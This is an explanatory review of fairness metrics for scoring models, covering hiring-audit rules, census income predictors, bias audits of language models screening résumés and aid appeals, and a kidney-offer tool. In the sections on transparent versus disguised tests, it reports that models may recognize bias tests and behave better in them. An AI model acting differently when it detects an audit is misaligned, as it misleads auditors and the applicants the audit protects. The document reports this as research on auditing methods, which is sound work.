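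Employers were also used to such ratios from the federal guidelines, though this argument has weakened since the city adopted the rule. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcing the law against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination. But no whole-distribution measure has an established pass mark. Chen advised the city not to write any single metric or threshold into the rules, to accept several valid ones, and to require tests of statistical significance.

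The median's weakness is that few employers select as many as half of their applicants. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. If it filled every position from these applications, it hired about 3.5% of applicants. A screening tool would pass more people than that to an interview, but probably far fewer than half. In the example with standard deviations of 6 and 14, a cut-off of 70 selects about 4% of all candidates, nearly all of them from group *b*, even though the median ratio is exactly 1.

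The rule lists what an audit must contain "at a minimum", so an auditor can also report the impact ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, or at two or three likely cut-offs if it varies. This uses the same data and takes only a few more minutes.

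## Income predictors trained to close the mean gap

New York's auditors test finished software, but developers can also build a fairness measure into a model's training, and the mean gap is a popular choice. The usual test case is a model that predicts from census answers whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's score is its estimated probability that the person does, and researchers usually count a score of 0.5 or more as a yes.

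### Parity at every cut-off

Strong demographic parity rules out a selection gap at any cut-off. To measure how far a model falls short, Jiang and colleagues imagine drawing the cut-off at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and calculate the average selection gap. The selection gaps over all cut-offs, without their signs, add up to the Wasserstein distance. This scale has length 1, so their average is the same number:

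$$\text{average selection gap} = \int_0^1 |F(t) - G(t)|\,dt = W(P, Q).$$

A Wasserstein distance of 0.08 between men's and women's scores therefore means that their selection rates differ by an average of 8 percentage points across all cut-offs. However, this average gives a cut-off of 0.02, which hardly anyone would use, as much weight as one of 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues also show that the Wasserstein distance measures how many decisions a correction would change. If a developer raises someone's score from 0.3 to 0.5, the decision about that person changes only if the cut-off lies between the two values. The probability of this is 0.2 if all cut-offs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The average distance that scores move is therefore the expected share of people whose decision changes. To equalize the distributions with the fewest changes, the developer moves every group to the distribution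 with the smallest average Wasserstein distance from them, weighted by group size. People keep their rank within their group, so a woman at the 90th percentile of women receives the score at the 90th percentile of the common distribution.

In one of their experiments, correcting scores for a single cut-off increased the average disparity over all cut-offs. The model predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, and the groups were five age bands. One correction added a constant to each group's scores to bring the selection rates together at a cut-off of 0.5. It reduced the total disparity at that cut-off from 0.135 to 0.018. But the average disparity over all cut-offs, summed over pairs of groups, rose from 0.61 to 1.06, because a shift that aligns two groups at one point can push them apart elsewhere. Giving every group the score distribution of the whole dataset, rank by rank,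 instead reduced this average from 0.61 to 0.06. Both corrections raised the error rate from 9.4% to 9.7%.

### What a mean-gap penalty does to the scores

A model trained with a penalty on the mean gap can close the gap without changing whom it selects. Suppose it gives a score of 0.9 to 30% of men and 10% of women, and 0.1 to everyone else. The averages are 0.34 and 0.18, a gap of 0.16. Training can close this gap by raising the other 90% of women from 0.1 to 0.278, which brings both averages to 0.34. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model still selects the same 30% of men and 10% of women. The Wasserstein distance rises from 0.16 to 0.25, because the share of women selected is now 70 percentage points higher than the share of men at cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.278, and still 20 points lower at cut-offs between 0.278 and 0.9.

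Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, looked for this effect in real networks. They used four datasets drawn from US census surveys:

- Adult, with 45,222 people from the 1994 census data
- KDD Census, with 284,556 people
- ACS-Income, with 1.66 million people from the American Community Survey
- ACS-Employment, from the same survey, with 3.2 million people and employment rather than income as the outcome

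For each one they trained a neural network for accuracy alone and another with a penalty on the mean gap, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives six of their comparisons in percentage points:

| Data and groups | Mean gap, no penalty | Mean gap, penalty | Wasserstein, no penalty | Wasserstein, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 25.9 | 1.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 |
| Adult, race | 20.0 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 10.8 |
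| ACS-Employment, sex | 6.7 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| ACS-Income, race | 7.5 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| ACS-Income, sex | 8.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| KDD Census, race | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, the mean gap was a good measure of disparity in these data. It equalled or nearly equalled the Wasserstein distance because one group was ahead at practically every cut-off. Training with the penalty made the mean gap less reliable. For men and women in Adult, it reduced the mean gap by 95% but the Wasserstein distance by only 50%, to 12.9 points. About 7.1 of those points come from cut-offs that favour one sex and 5.8 from cut-offs that favour the other.

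Training narrowed the gap in decisions less than the gap in mean scores. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the selection gap between men and women in Adult fell from 21.8 to 15.6 points, while accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.0%. An auditor who checked decisions at 0.5 would have seen the remaining gap. That check is not reliable either, because Han and colleagues also show an ACS-Income model whose mean gap and selection gap at 0.5 are both close to zero, although the score distributions for men and women clearly differ.

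The last two rows of the table are exceptions. For men and women in ACS-Income, the penalty reduced both measures by the same 79.92%, so one sex stayed ahead throughout the score distribution, but by a smaller margin. Training on the mean gap therefore risks cancellation, which is common in these data but does not always happen.

### Two areas between curves

Han and colleagues want to replace the mean gap with two measures. One is the area between the groups' density curves, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which show how common each score is. The other is the area between their cumulative curves:

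$$\text{density area} = \int_0^1 |f_0(x) - f_1(x)|\,dx, \qquad \text{cumulative area} = \int_0^1 |F_0(x) - F_1(x)|\,dx$$

Both measures already existed under other names. The density area is twice the total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The cumulative area is the Wasserstein distance, which is also the average selection gap that Jiang and colleagues used four years earlier. Han and colleagues acknowledge these connections, and their contribution is more in the experiments than in the formulas.

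They illustrate the weakness of averages with eleven people. Five belong to one group and have scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The other six all score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, because the single score of 0.9 makes up for the four low ones. No score occurs in both groups, so the density area has its maximum value of 2. The Wasserstein distance is 0.16, and the selection gaps show where it comes from:

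| Cut-off | Five-person group selected | Six-person group selected | Gap × width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

The gaps favour different groups, so they cancel in the average. A Wasserstein distance of 0.16 is a fair summary here, but the maximum density area would be the same even if the six people had scored 0.41.

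Another example in the paper shows how the gap in selection rates depends on the cut-off. One group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. At a cut-off of 0.5, one person in each group is selected, so the gap is zero. At a cut-off of 0.6, nobody in the first group and one of the two people in the second are selected, so the gap is 0.5, not the 0.67 the paper reports. The example is a good argument against testing a single cut-off, but not against using the mean gap. The mean gap here is 0.10, which equals the Wasserstein distance because the second group's score is higher at every rank.

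Han and colleagues want a measure to be zero only when the distributions are identical, and to stay the same when all the scores are rescaled without changing their order. Both areas meet the first requirement, but only the density area meets the second. The cumulative area nevertheless looks better in their results. One of the networks they trained on Adult gave men and women nearly the same scores, with a cumulative area of 0.006. Its density area was 0.88, little better than the 0.99 for the network with no fairness training, and varied enormously between runs. Like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the density area can be close to its maximum even when the groups' scores differ only slightly.

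The density area is also harder to estimate, because the auditor must first smooth the scores into a curve. The paper's density area for men and women in ACS-Income is 0.147, which implies a total variation distance of 0.074. The Wasserstein distance is 0.080, but for scores between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed the total variation distance, so smoothing has probably hidden part of the difference.

### The accuracy cost of equal distributions

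The network with nearly identical scores came from adversarial training. A second network is trained to predict each person's group from the score, while the first is trained to predict income and make the second's task as hard as possible. This produced the smallest Wasserstein distances across the census datasets, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3% for men and women in Adult. About 76% of people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate and would satisfy strong demographic parity perfectly.

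Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy, because they counted models with small mean gaps as fair. Some conflict is unavoidable in these data. About 30% of men in Adult earn more than $50,000, compared with just over a tenth of women, and a model with equal score distributions cannot reproduce that difference. (Whether it should is a separate question, which matters more for criminal risk scores.) But the loss of nine points comes mostly from the method. Jiang and colleagues also used Adult, with four groups defined by sex and race, and their results differ widely between methods:

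| Method | Error rate at 0.5 | Disparity over all cut-offs, summed over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 14.2% | 0.81 |
| Rank matching to the whole dataset's distribution | 16.5% | 0.06 |
| Wasserstein penalty, sex and race among the inputs | 19.9% | 0.04 |
| Wasserstein penalty, sex and race not among the inputs | 23.0% | 0.02 |

Rank matching removed more than 90% of the disparity and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The penalized model without sex and race among its inputs was barely more accurate than answering "no" for everyone. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the system may use a person's group when it scores them. Rank matching has to, because it adjusts men's and women's scores differently. Jiang and colleagues point out that rules on the use of sensitive attributes may forbid this, and lenders and employers under such rules face the larger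 loss of accuracy.

The results on crime data show the extreme case. The task was to predict whether a community's crime rate was in the top 30%. The unconstrained model misclassified 11.6% of communities. The model with the Wasserstein penalty had no disparity at a cut-off of 0.5, but it misclassified 31.3%. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given about the same error rate. Anyone reporting a very small distance should therefore also report accuracy and compare it with that of a constant prediction.

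### Parity only in the decision region

De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Centric Fairness*, accept that one cut-off is too few but consider the whole range too many. A company that offers discounts to customers who are likely to leave can afford to contact only those with high scores. Nobody acts on the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, so forcing the groups to match there makes the predictions worse without helping anyone. They propose measuring and enforcing parity only in the decision region, the range of scores in which a cut-off might actually be set. If the lowest plausible cut-off is τ, the two areas become

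$$\text{density area}_\tau = \int_\tau^1 |f_0(x) - f_1(x)|\,dx, \qquad \text{cumulative area}_\tau = \int_\tau^1 |F_0(x) - F_1(x)|\,dx.$$

They prefer the cumulative version because it accounts for how far apart the scores are. However, a narrower region automatically gives a smaller value, so the auditor has to divide the restricted area by the region's width, 1 − τ, to get the average selection gap. In one of their datasets, the restricted area for τ = 0.7 was 0.06 before any correction. Dividing by 0.3 gives an average gap of about 20 percentage points across the cut-offs that the company might use.

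De Vos and colleagues first tried penalizing differences above τ directly during training. Even a very small penalty pushed everyone's score below τ. With nobody above τ in either group, the restricted distance is zero, but the company has no customers to contact. A distance over part of the scale is therefore as open to gaming as an average. Their final method penalizes the Wasserstein distance between the scores of the same top percentage of each group, for instance the top 20% of men and the top 20% of women. The percentage is the share of people whom an unconstrained model scores above τ.

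They tested the method on 7,032 customers in a public telecom dataset, 44,942 customers in a private dataset and the Adult data. To control the amount of bias in the telecom data, they took the customers of one sex who had stayed and relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of them as having left, starting with those who had the highest scores. They compared their method with a penalty on the whole distribution, using 20 penalty strengths for each. Their measures of predictive quality and fairness both covered only cut-offs above τ.

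On all three datasets, the restricted penalty gave better predictions at the same level of disparity. Its advantage in the telecom data grew as the bias increased and as τ rose from 0.5 to 0.8. At the lowest level of bias, the two methods performed about equally because there was little disparity to remove. They are also identical at τ = 0, where the region is the whole scale. A moderate penalty did little harm to the predictions in the two customer datasets and sometimes improved them, whereas in Adult even the slightest penalty made them worse.

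These results support the method for a company that will never go below τ. But the comparison does not count the parity that the whole-range penalty achieves at lower scores, so it cannot show whether that parity is worth having. Han and colleagues had already argued that it is, because cut-offs change. Universities have different numbers of places and applicants each year, and a doctor may lower the threshold for a diagnosis if the disease runs in the patient's family. De Vos and colleagues agree that budgets and lending capacity change, so they protect a range of cut-offs. Their method fails only if a cut-off moves outside that range, where it guarantees nothing.

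Reusing scores makes this more likely. De Vos and colleagues recommend customer-churn models partly because a company can use one model for several campaigns, each of which may have its own budget and cut-off. A lender might first use a score to approve loans and later use it to set interest rates, where every difference in score affects someone's payments. The score's developer may not learn of the new use.

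The best range over which to train for parity therefore depends on who controls the score. A company that uses its own score for one purpose can usually name the lowest cut-off it would consider, while a vendor that sells scores to many customers can't. The company has little reason to sacrifice accuracy for parity below that cut-off. Measuring the distance doesn't make predictions less accurate, as training for parity can, so an auditor can report it for both the decision region and the full scale.

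### Partial parity

Recent work has mostly sought ways to allow some difference between the distributions. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the developer set a tolerance for the distance between any two groups, and derives the most accurate predictions within it. For two groups and squared error, the paper gives exact formulas. These compare people at the same rank in each group, and depend on which version of the Wasserstein distance the developer limits. The ordinary version measures the average gap between predictions at the same rank, another measures the root-mean-square gap, and the strictest measures the largest gap.

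Suppose a model predicts incomes, and men's predictions exceed those of equally ranked women by $1,000 in the bottom third, $4,000 in the middle third and $10,000 in the top third. A tolerance of $3,000 then has these effects:

| What the tolerance limits | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Average gap | $0 | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Root-mean-square gap | $500 | $1,900 | $4,800 |
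| Largest gap | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

A limit on the average gap reduces every gap by the same amount, here $2,500, but not below zero. This removes the small gaps and leaves most of the large one. If the scores decide who gets a well-paid job, this is the worst of the three options for women, although its distance is the most familiar. The formulas keep the overall average prediction at each rank unchanged, so the smaller group's predictions move further. If one group makes up 10% of the population, its predictions account for 90% of the adjustment. Wang and colleagues applied the method to income data from California and found that developers can trade accuracy against parity by changing the tolerance.

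Other researchers, like De Vos and colleagues, restrict parity to part of the distribution. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires parity only at a finite number of chosen score levels or percentiles. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this method reduced the differences between groups while preserving predictive performance. The constraints are easy to explain if they correspond to cut-offs written into a policy, though a model could satisfy them while the groups' score distributions still differ between the chosen points. *FairPOT* (2025) shifts only the top part of one group's scores towards the other's, by an adjustable amount.

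There is also a practical reason to work with whole distributions. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) reports that training for parity in the decisions alone often gives unstable solutions. In its experiments, a Wasserstein penalty brought the groups' predicted probabilities closer together, and adding privacy protection for the training data hardly affected the model's fit.

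For testing finished models, the choice between distances may matter less than the debate suggests. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares predictions for pairs of racial groups in income data:

| Pair | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| White and Other | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Other and Black | 0.22 | 0.14 |

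The source labels the first column as p-values, but the numbers make sense only as distances. Both measures rank the pairs in the same order. For scores between 0 and 1, Asian people and the "Other" group differ by 34 points at the worst cut-off and by 26 points on average across cut-offs. Auditors can also estimate such distances without storing every prediction. *Sublinear Algorithms for Wasserstein and Total Variation Distances* (2025) does this by sorting two ACS-Income models' predictions for men and women into buckets.

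Neither tolerances nor decision regions determine which members of each group receive the high scores. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with small overall gaps can still treat men and women very differently within a subset, such as married people. Its method pairs each person with a similar person of the other sex and penalizes the average difference between their scores. This also limits the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, which can't exceed the average difference within pairs because it is the smallest average difference over all ways of matching one group's scores to the other's.

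In a Dutch dataset, they compared models that all had a mean gap of about 12 points between men and women:

| Training method | Gap among married people | Gap among unmarried people |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the mean gap | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial training | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| Reduction, an established method for fair classification | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| Matched pairs | 15.2 | 3.6 |

Matching gave the smallest gap in both subsets, with accuracy close to the best competitor's. The improvement for married people was modest, and their gap remained larger than the overall one. Kim and colleagues trained all the models on sex alone, so an auditor who also compared only men and women overall would have rated the four methods equally fair.

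## Résumé screening by language models: which measure predicts who is selected

An employer with far more applicants than vacancies usually ranks them and takes the top few, so there is no fixed cut-off to test. Applicants experience the selection gap, so a measure calculated from their scores is useful if it predicts that gap. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested four measures this way in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, using scores from large language models (LLMs). On résumés, the mean gap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance all failed to predict the selection gap. The rank-biserial correlation, which uses only the order of the candidates, predicted it well.

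### Simulated hiring rounds

The ten models came from Meta, Google and smaller developers, and ranged from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each of four jobs (software engineer, financial analyst, human resources specialist and retail worker), the researchers had GPT-3.5 write six résumés of varying strength. They added names typical of eight groups: white, Black, Asian and Hispanic women and men. The researchers prompted each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the candidate was a good fit. The candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two answers added up to 1.

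The researchers simulated 1,800 hiring rounds. Each pool had eight candidates, one from each group, and the *k* highest-scoring candidates were selected, for *k* from 1 to 5. Each selection gap compares one of the other groups with white men, the reference group.

In another task, the models graded English essays from 1 to 5. Students from ten Asian countries and regions wrote some of the essays, and native English speakers wrote the rest. Each pool had ten essays, the quotas again went up to five, and native speakers were the reference group in 1,200 rounds.

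Each combination of a model, a job or essay topic, and a group other than the reference group gives one value of each measure and one selection gap, for a total of 280 comparisons for résumés and 200 for essays. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the selection gap when only one candidate was selected, where 1 means the measure tracked the gap perfectly and 0 means it did not track it at all. The "qualified" columns include only strong résumés, or essays that human raters had placed in the top half.

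| Measure | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Wasserstein | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Mean gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance barely predicted who was selected. Most of the measures predicted selection better as the quota grew to about three places, but the mean gap's correlation never rose above 0.19. For essays, all four measures predicted selection reasonably well when all candidates were included.

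The comparison is slightly uneven. Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein have no direction, so the researchers compared them with the size of the selection gap, but they also credited the other two measures for predicting which group was ahead. This cannot explain the mean gap's low score of 0.13, because the mean gap has a direction.

*The Mismeasure of Man and Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024), a longer first version by the same team, gives an example in which the mean gap wrongly predicts which group is selected more often. Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than white men. But when two of the eight candidates were selected, white men's selection rate was 7 percentage points higher than Black men's and 3 points higher than Hispanic men's.

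An auditor might also use these measures to choose the fairest model. For the financial analyst and retail jobs, the mean gap, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein all ranked the two models with the largest selection gaps as the two least biased, so a company that relied on any of the three would have chosen one of those two. The ranking by rank-biserial correlation was much closer to the ranking by selection gap.

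### Why a long tail of low scores misleads

Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the shape of the score distributions is responsible. The models gave most résumés very high scores and a few much lower ones, so the distributions were skewed and had heavy tails. The essay scores were more balanced. To see how a tail can make the mean misleading, suppose 90% of group A score 0.980 and 10% score 0.400, while everyone in group B scores 0.979. Group B has the higher mean, 0.979 against 0.922, but the highest scores all belong to group A.

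| | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.057 in favour of group B |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.059 |
| One candidate from each group, one place | Group A wins 90% of the time |

The low scores in group A account for nearly all of the mean gap and the Wasserstein distance, but those candidates would also have lost with a score of 0.9. A difference of one thousandth at the top of the scale decides the other 90% of contests and hardly affects either measure. Jensen-Shannon divergence could miss this difference too, because an auditor has to sort continuous scores into bins first, and 0.979 and 0.980 would probably fall in the same bin.

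The example also suggests why the Wasserstein distance and the mean gap ranked the ten models identically. The two are equal in size when the groups' cumulative curves do not cross, and nearly equal when the curves cross only where the scores are crowded together. The ranking combined each model's results across groups and ignored their signs, so the direction of the mean gap did not affect it. The curves for Llama2-7B probably crossed, because a group that is ahead at every cut-off should not do worse in randomly drawn pools.

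Models also differ in how much of the scale they use, which may matter as much as skew. If one model spreads its scores from 0 to 1 and another scores everyone between 0.95 and 0.96, the second will have a tiny mean gap even if it always ranks the same group last. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores would remove part of this problem, but Cyberey and colleagues did not test this.

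The contrast between résumés and essays is weaker evidence for the study's explanation than it looks. The résumés differed between groups only in the names, so any gap came from small reactions to names. The essays were real texts by writers with different levels of English, so the models were scoring differences in the writing itself. Large gaps are easier to predict with any measure. With only two tasks, the study cannot separate the effect of skewed scores from that of larger gaps.

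### What the rank-biserial correlation measures

To calculate the rank-biserial correlation, an auditor compares every member of group A with every member of group B and subtracts the share of pairs that B wins from the share that A wins:

$$RB(A,B) = P(s_A > s_B) - P(s_A < s_B)$$

The result is 1 if everyone in group A scores higher than everyone in group B, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if each group outscores the other equally often. In the invented example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in favour of group A. Stretching the scale does not change it, and neither does moving a low score even lower. It is a rescaled version of the Mann-Whitney U, which comes with a significance test, and of the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random member of group A outscores a random member of group B, with ties counting as half. The rank-biserial correlation equals 2 × AUC − 1.

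The rank-biserial correlation tracks the selection gap closely partly because of how the two are defined. If one candidate from each group competes for a single place and there are no ties, group A's selection rate is the share of pairs it wins, and the selection gap equals the rank-biserial correlation exactly. With eight candidates, the other six also affect who is selected, so the match is looser, but both measures still come from the same model scores. The correlation of 0.86 shows that the order of candidates within pairs is a good guide to selection from a pool of eight, but not that the measure would predict a human recruiter's decisions or the treatment of new applicants.

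Chen and colleagues found support for this reading in pairwise experiments, where they showed the models two résumés at a time and asked for the better candidate. The "mean gap" here was the share of pairs in which the model consistently preferred one group's candidate. Its correlation with the selection gap was 0.85, compared with 0.86 for the rank-biserial correlation. An average can therefore predict selection about as well as the rank-biserial correlation if it averages wins instead of scores.

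The rank-biserial correlation can also miss large differences in who is selected. If two groups have symmetric score distributions with the same centre but different spreads, each group has the higher score in half of the cross-group pairs, so the correlation is zero, as is the mean gap. The groups in the New York section, for example, have scores centred on 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14. If an employer hires the highest scorer from a pool of four people from each group, that person comes from the group with the wider spread about 78% of the time.

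Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, raise the same objection to fairness criteria that compare groups' AUCs. In their example, a bank's score separates people who will repay from people who won't equally well in two groups, as measured by the AUC. But at the strict cut-offs a cautious bank would use, creditworthy people in one group are much less likely to get a loan. Vogel et al. therefore require similar rates at chosen points in the range the bank cares about, which is the idea behind the decision region.

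The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest selection gap at any cut-off, would have detected the gap in both problem cases. It is 0.90 for the groups with the long tail and 0.19 for the groups with different spreads. However, the largest gap may occur at a cut-off that nobody uses. Cyberey and colleagues did not include this distance, so their study does not show how it would have ranked the ten models.

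### Newer models

The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, and the direction of bias has changed since. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications, identical except for a typically white or typically Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. The models made yes/no decisions, so comparing whole distributions would have added nothing to the difference in approval rates.

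An old result about which group a model favours is therefore a poor guide to current models. The result about measures should last longer, since it depends on the shape of the scores and the size of the quota. Newer models still use the scale differently from one another. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four recent models score résumés from 0 to 100 and, separately, decide whether to shortlist them. The cut-off at which a model's scores best matched its own decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 65 would usually mean "shortlist" from the first two models and "reject" from the others.

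In the same study, MiniMax-M3 gave three versions of a software engineer's résumé different scores but shortlisted all three every time. The original averaged 72.0, the version without three required qualifications averaged 59.5, and the version with three additional desirable qualifications averaged 81.2. If two groups had differed as much as the weakest and strongest versions, an audit of scores would have found a gap of more than 20 points, while an audit of decisions would have found none.

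### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Most audits ask for judgements in only one format, but *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used three. Fourteen models judged 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, with names indicating the applicant's race and sex. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, or divided $10,000 between appeals.

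When rating applicants, the models slightly favoured minorities. Black applicants received 0.09 points more than white applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 more and Asian applicants 0.05 more. When ranking them, the models placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than white applicants, with no clear difference between Black and white applicants. An auditor would therefore have reported a small advantage for Asian applicants from the ratings alone, but a small disadvantage from the rankings alone.

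Lukk also compared transparent and disguised tests. In a transparent test of race, four appeals are identical except for the names. In a disguised test, the appeals also describe different situations, and each race appears equally often with each situation across the whole set.

| Dividing $10,000 | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by race that ended in an equal split (median model) | 100% | 2% |
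| Average size of the gap by race | $36 | $121 |
| Average size of the gap by sex | $25 | $102 |

Lukk concludes that tests with identical appeals understate the disparities that models would produce in practice. The models may recognize such tests and behave better in them. Lukk also acknowledges that equal shares are the right answer when the appeals are equal. The dollar figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Chance alone makes such an average larger than zero and can raise it more when the appeals differ, so part of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise.

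The effects of race and sex were small in any format. The reason an applicant needed help mattered far more. Applicants who had caused their own problems received $691 more than those whose problems came from a stigmatized cause such as drinking.

### A repeat in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The main tests used twelve profiles in each field, under 40 names. The models rated each profile, made a yes/no decision about it and ranked profiles in sets of four, with ties allowed.

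Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons, which covered four groups, three fields and three formats, was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the advantage Lukk had found. Their shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points, on an overall rate of 56%.

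These results do not rule out bias everywhere. In hiring, an extension of the ranking test was precise enough to exclude a penalty for Black applicants as large as the 0.067 positions Lukk found for Asian applicants. The smallest effects the test could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so it could have missed a 0.067-position penalty in either. Rerunning Lukk's own appeals on the five models gave effects in the same directions, but they were too uncertain to confirm the original findings. Lukk's ranking instructions also differed in requiring a strict order, so the original reversal may come partly from forcing models to separate applicants they would otherwise have ranked equally.

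Vohra and Ravikiran also found a simpler explanation for equal treatment in transparent tests, which is that models may tie any candidates with matching profiles. Their models ranked all four candidates equal when the profiles were otherwise identical, whether the names suggested different races or the candidates differed only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby. The ties are therefore not specific to race. But the models described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests as often as the race comparisons, 89% of the time, so the experiment cannot separate a reaction to identical profiles from a reaction to being tested.

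The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings at least as clearly as race or sex did. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these effects was too uncertain to establish that list order matters more.

The study also shows how a poorly assembled sample can mislead auditors. When the researchers reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.42 points lower than white applicants under one version. The test had mistakenly attached Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was close to zero. No measure of distance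 between score distributions could have revealed this error, because the distributions did differ.

### Ties, forced choices and the order of candidates

Of the format changes in these studies, allowing ties had the largest effect. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models résumés that differed only in a section on interests and community activities, which hinted at the candidate's ethnic background. When the models had to pick one of two candidates, minority candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, less than half the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But most of the models had favoured whichever candidate came first. Once they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. When the models scored each résumé separately, the difference between Anglo and minority candidates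 was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

The direction of the order effect also varies. The four models tested by Roy and colleagues favoured the second candidate. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé 58% more often when it came second than when it came first, and usually chose the weaker résumé when the stronger one came first. An auditor who always lists white men first could therefore find bias against them with one model and in their favour with another. Presenting every pair in both orders prevents this, but it also shows that some judgements are unreliable. In the résumé comparisons by Chen and colleagues, the share of inconsistent answers ranged from 17% for Llama3-70B to 64% for StableLM Zephyr 3B.

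*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 18 models deviated further from ideal behaviour when they scored and shortlisted résumés than when they compared résumés directly. However, the two deviations are not directly comparable because each format had a different ideal. In a direct comparison, the ideal was that a résumé with irrelevant personal details should win half the time. For scoring, it was that all 41 résumés for a job should tie for the top score, and a difference of a single point is enough to break a tie. The larger deviation in scoring may reflect this stricter standard.

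How an auditor asks for scores can therefore matter more than which measure they use. If every candidate ties, the mean gap, the Wasserstein distance and the rank-biserial correlation are all zero. If a model picks whoever comes first, all three can be nonzero for reasons unrelated to the candidates. The choice of measure matters once the format produces meaningful scores that vary, as the difference between 0.13 and 0.86 in the résumé test shows.

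An auditor should start with the employer's own prompt, scale and rules on ties. If the quota is also known, the auditor can draw pools from the scored applicants and calculate the selection gap directly, without a substitute measure. If the quota is unknown, calculating the gap at several plausible quotas is more informative than using the rank-biserial correlation alone, because it also shows differences in spread. These simulations need no further queries once the model has scored each applicant separately.

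## Kidney offers and criminal risk scores: comparing people with the same outcome

Many of the résumé audits compared candidates who differed only in their names, so any gap between groups was hard to justify. When a score predicts an event that is more common in one group, such as a death or a new arrest, even an accurate score will differ between the groups. To separate this difference from bias, researchers usually compare people who had the same outcome.

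### Three criteria for kidney predictions

Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, did this for a tool that US transplant surgeons use when they are offered a deceased donor's kidney. The tool predicts how long the patient would wait for a better kidney and how likely the patient is to die first. The United Network for Organ Sharing, where one of the researchers works, introduced it nationally in January 2023.

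The researchers define three criteria with KL divergence. Write $S$ for the score or prediction, $Y$ for the outcome, and $a$ and $b$ for the two groups. Independence compares the scores of everyone in each group, and is the same requirement as strong demographic parity:

$$KL\big(P(S \mid a)\,\|\,P(S \mid b)\big) = 0$$

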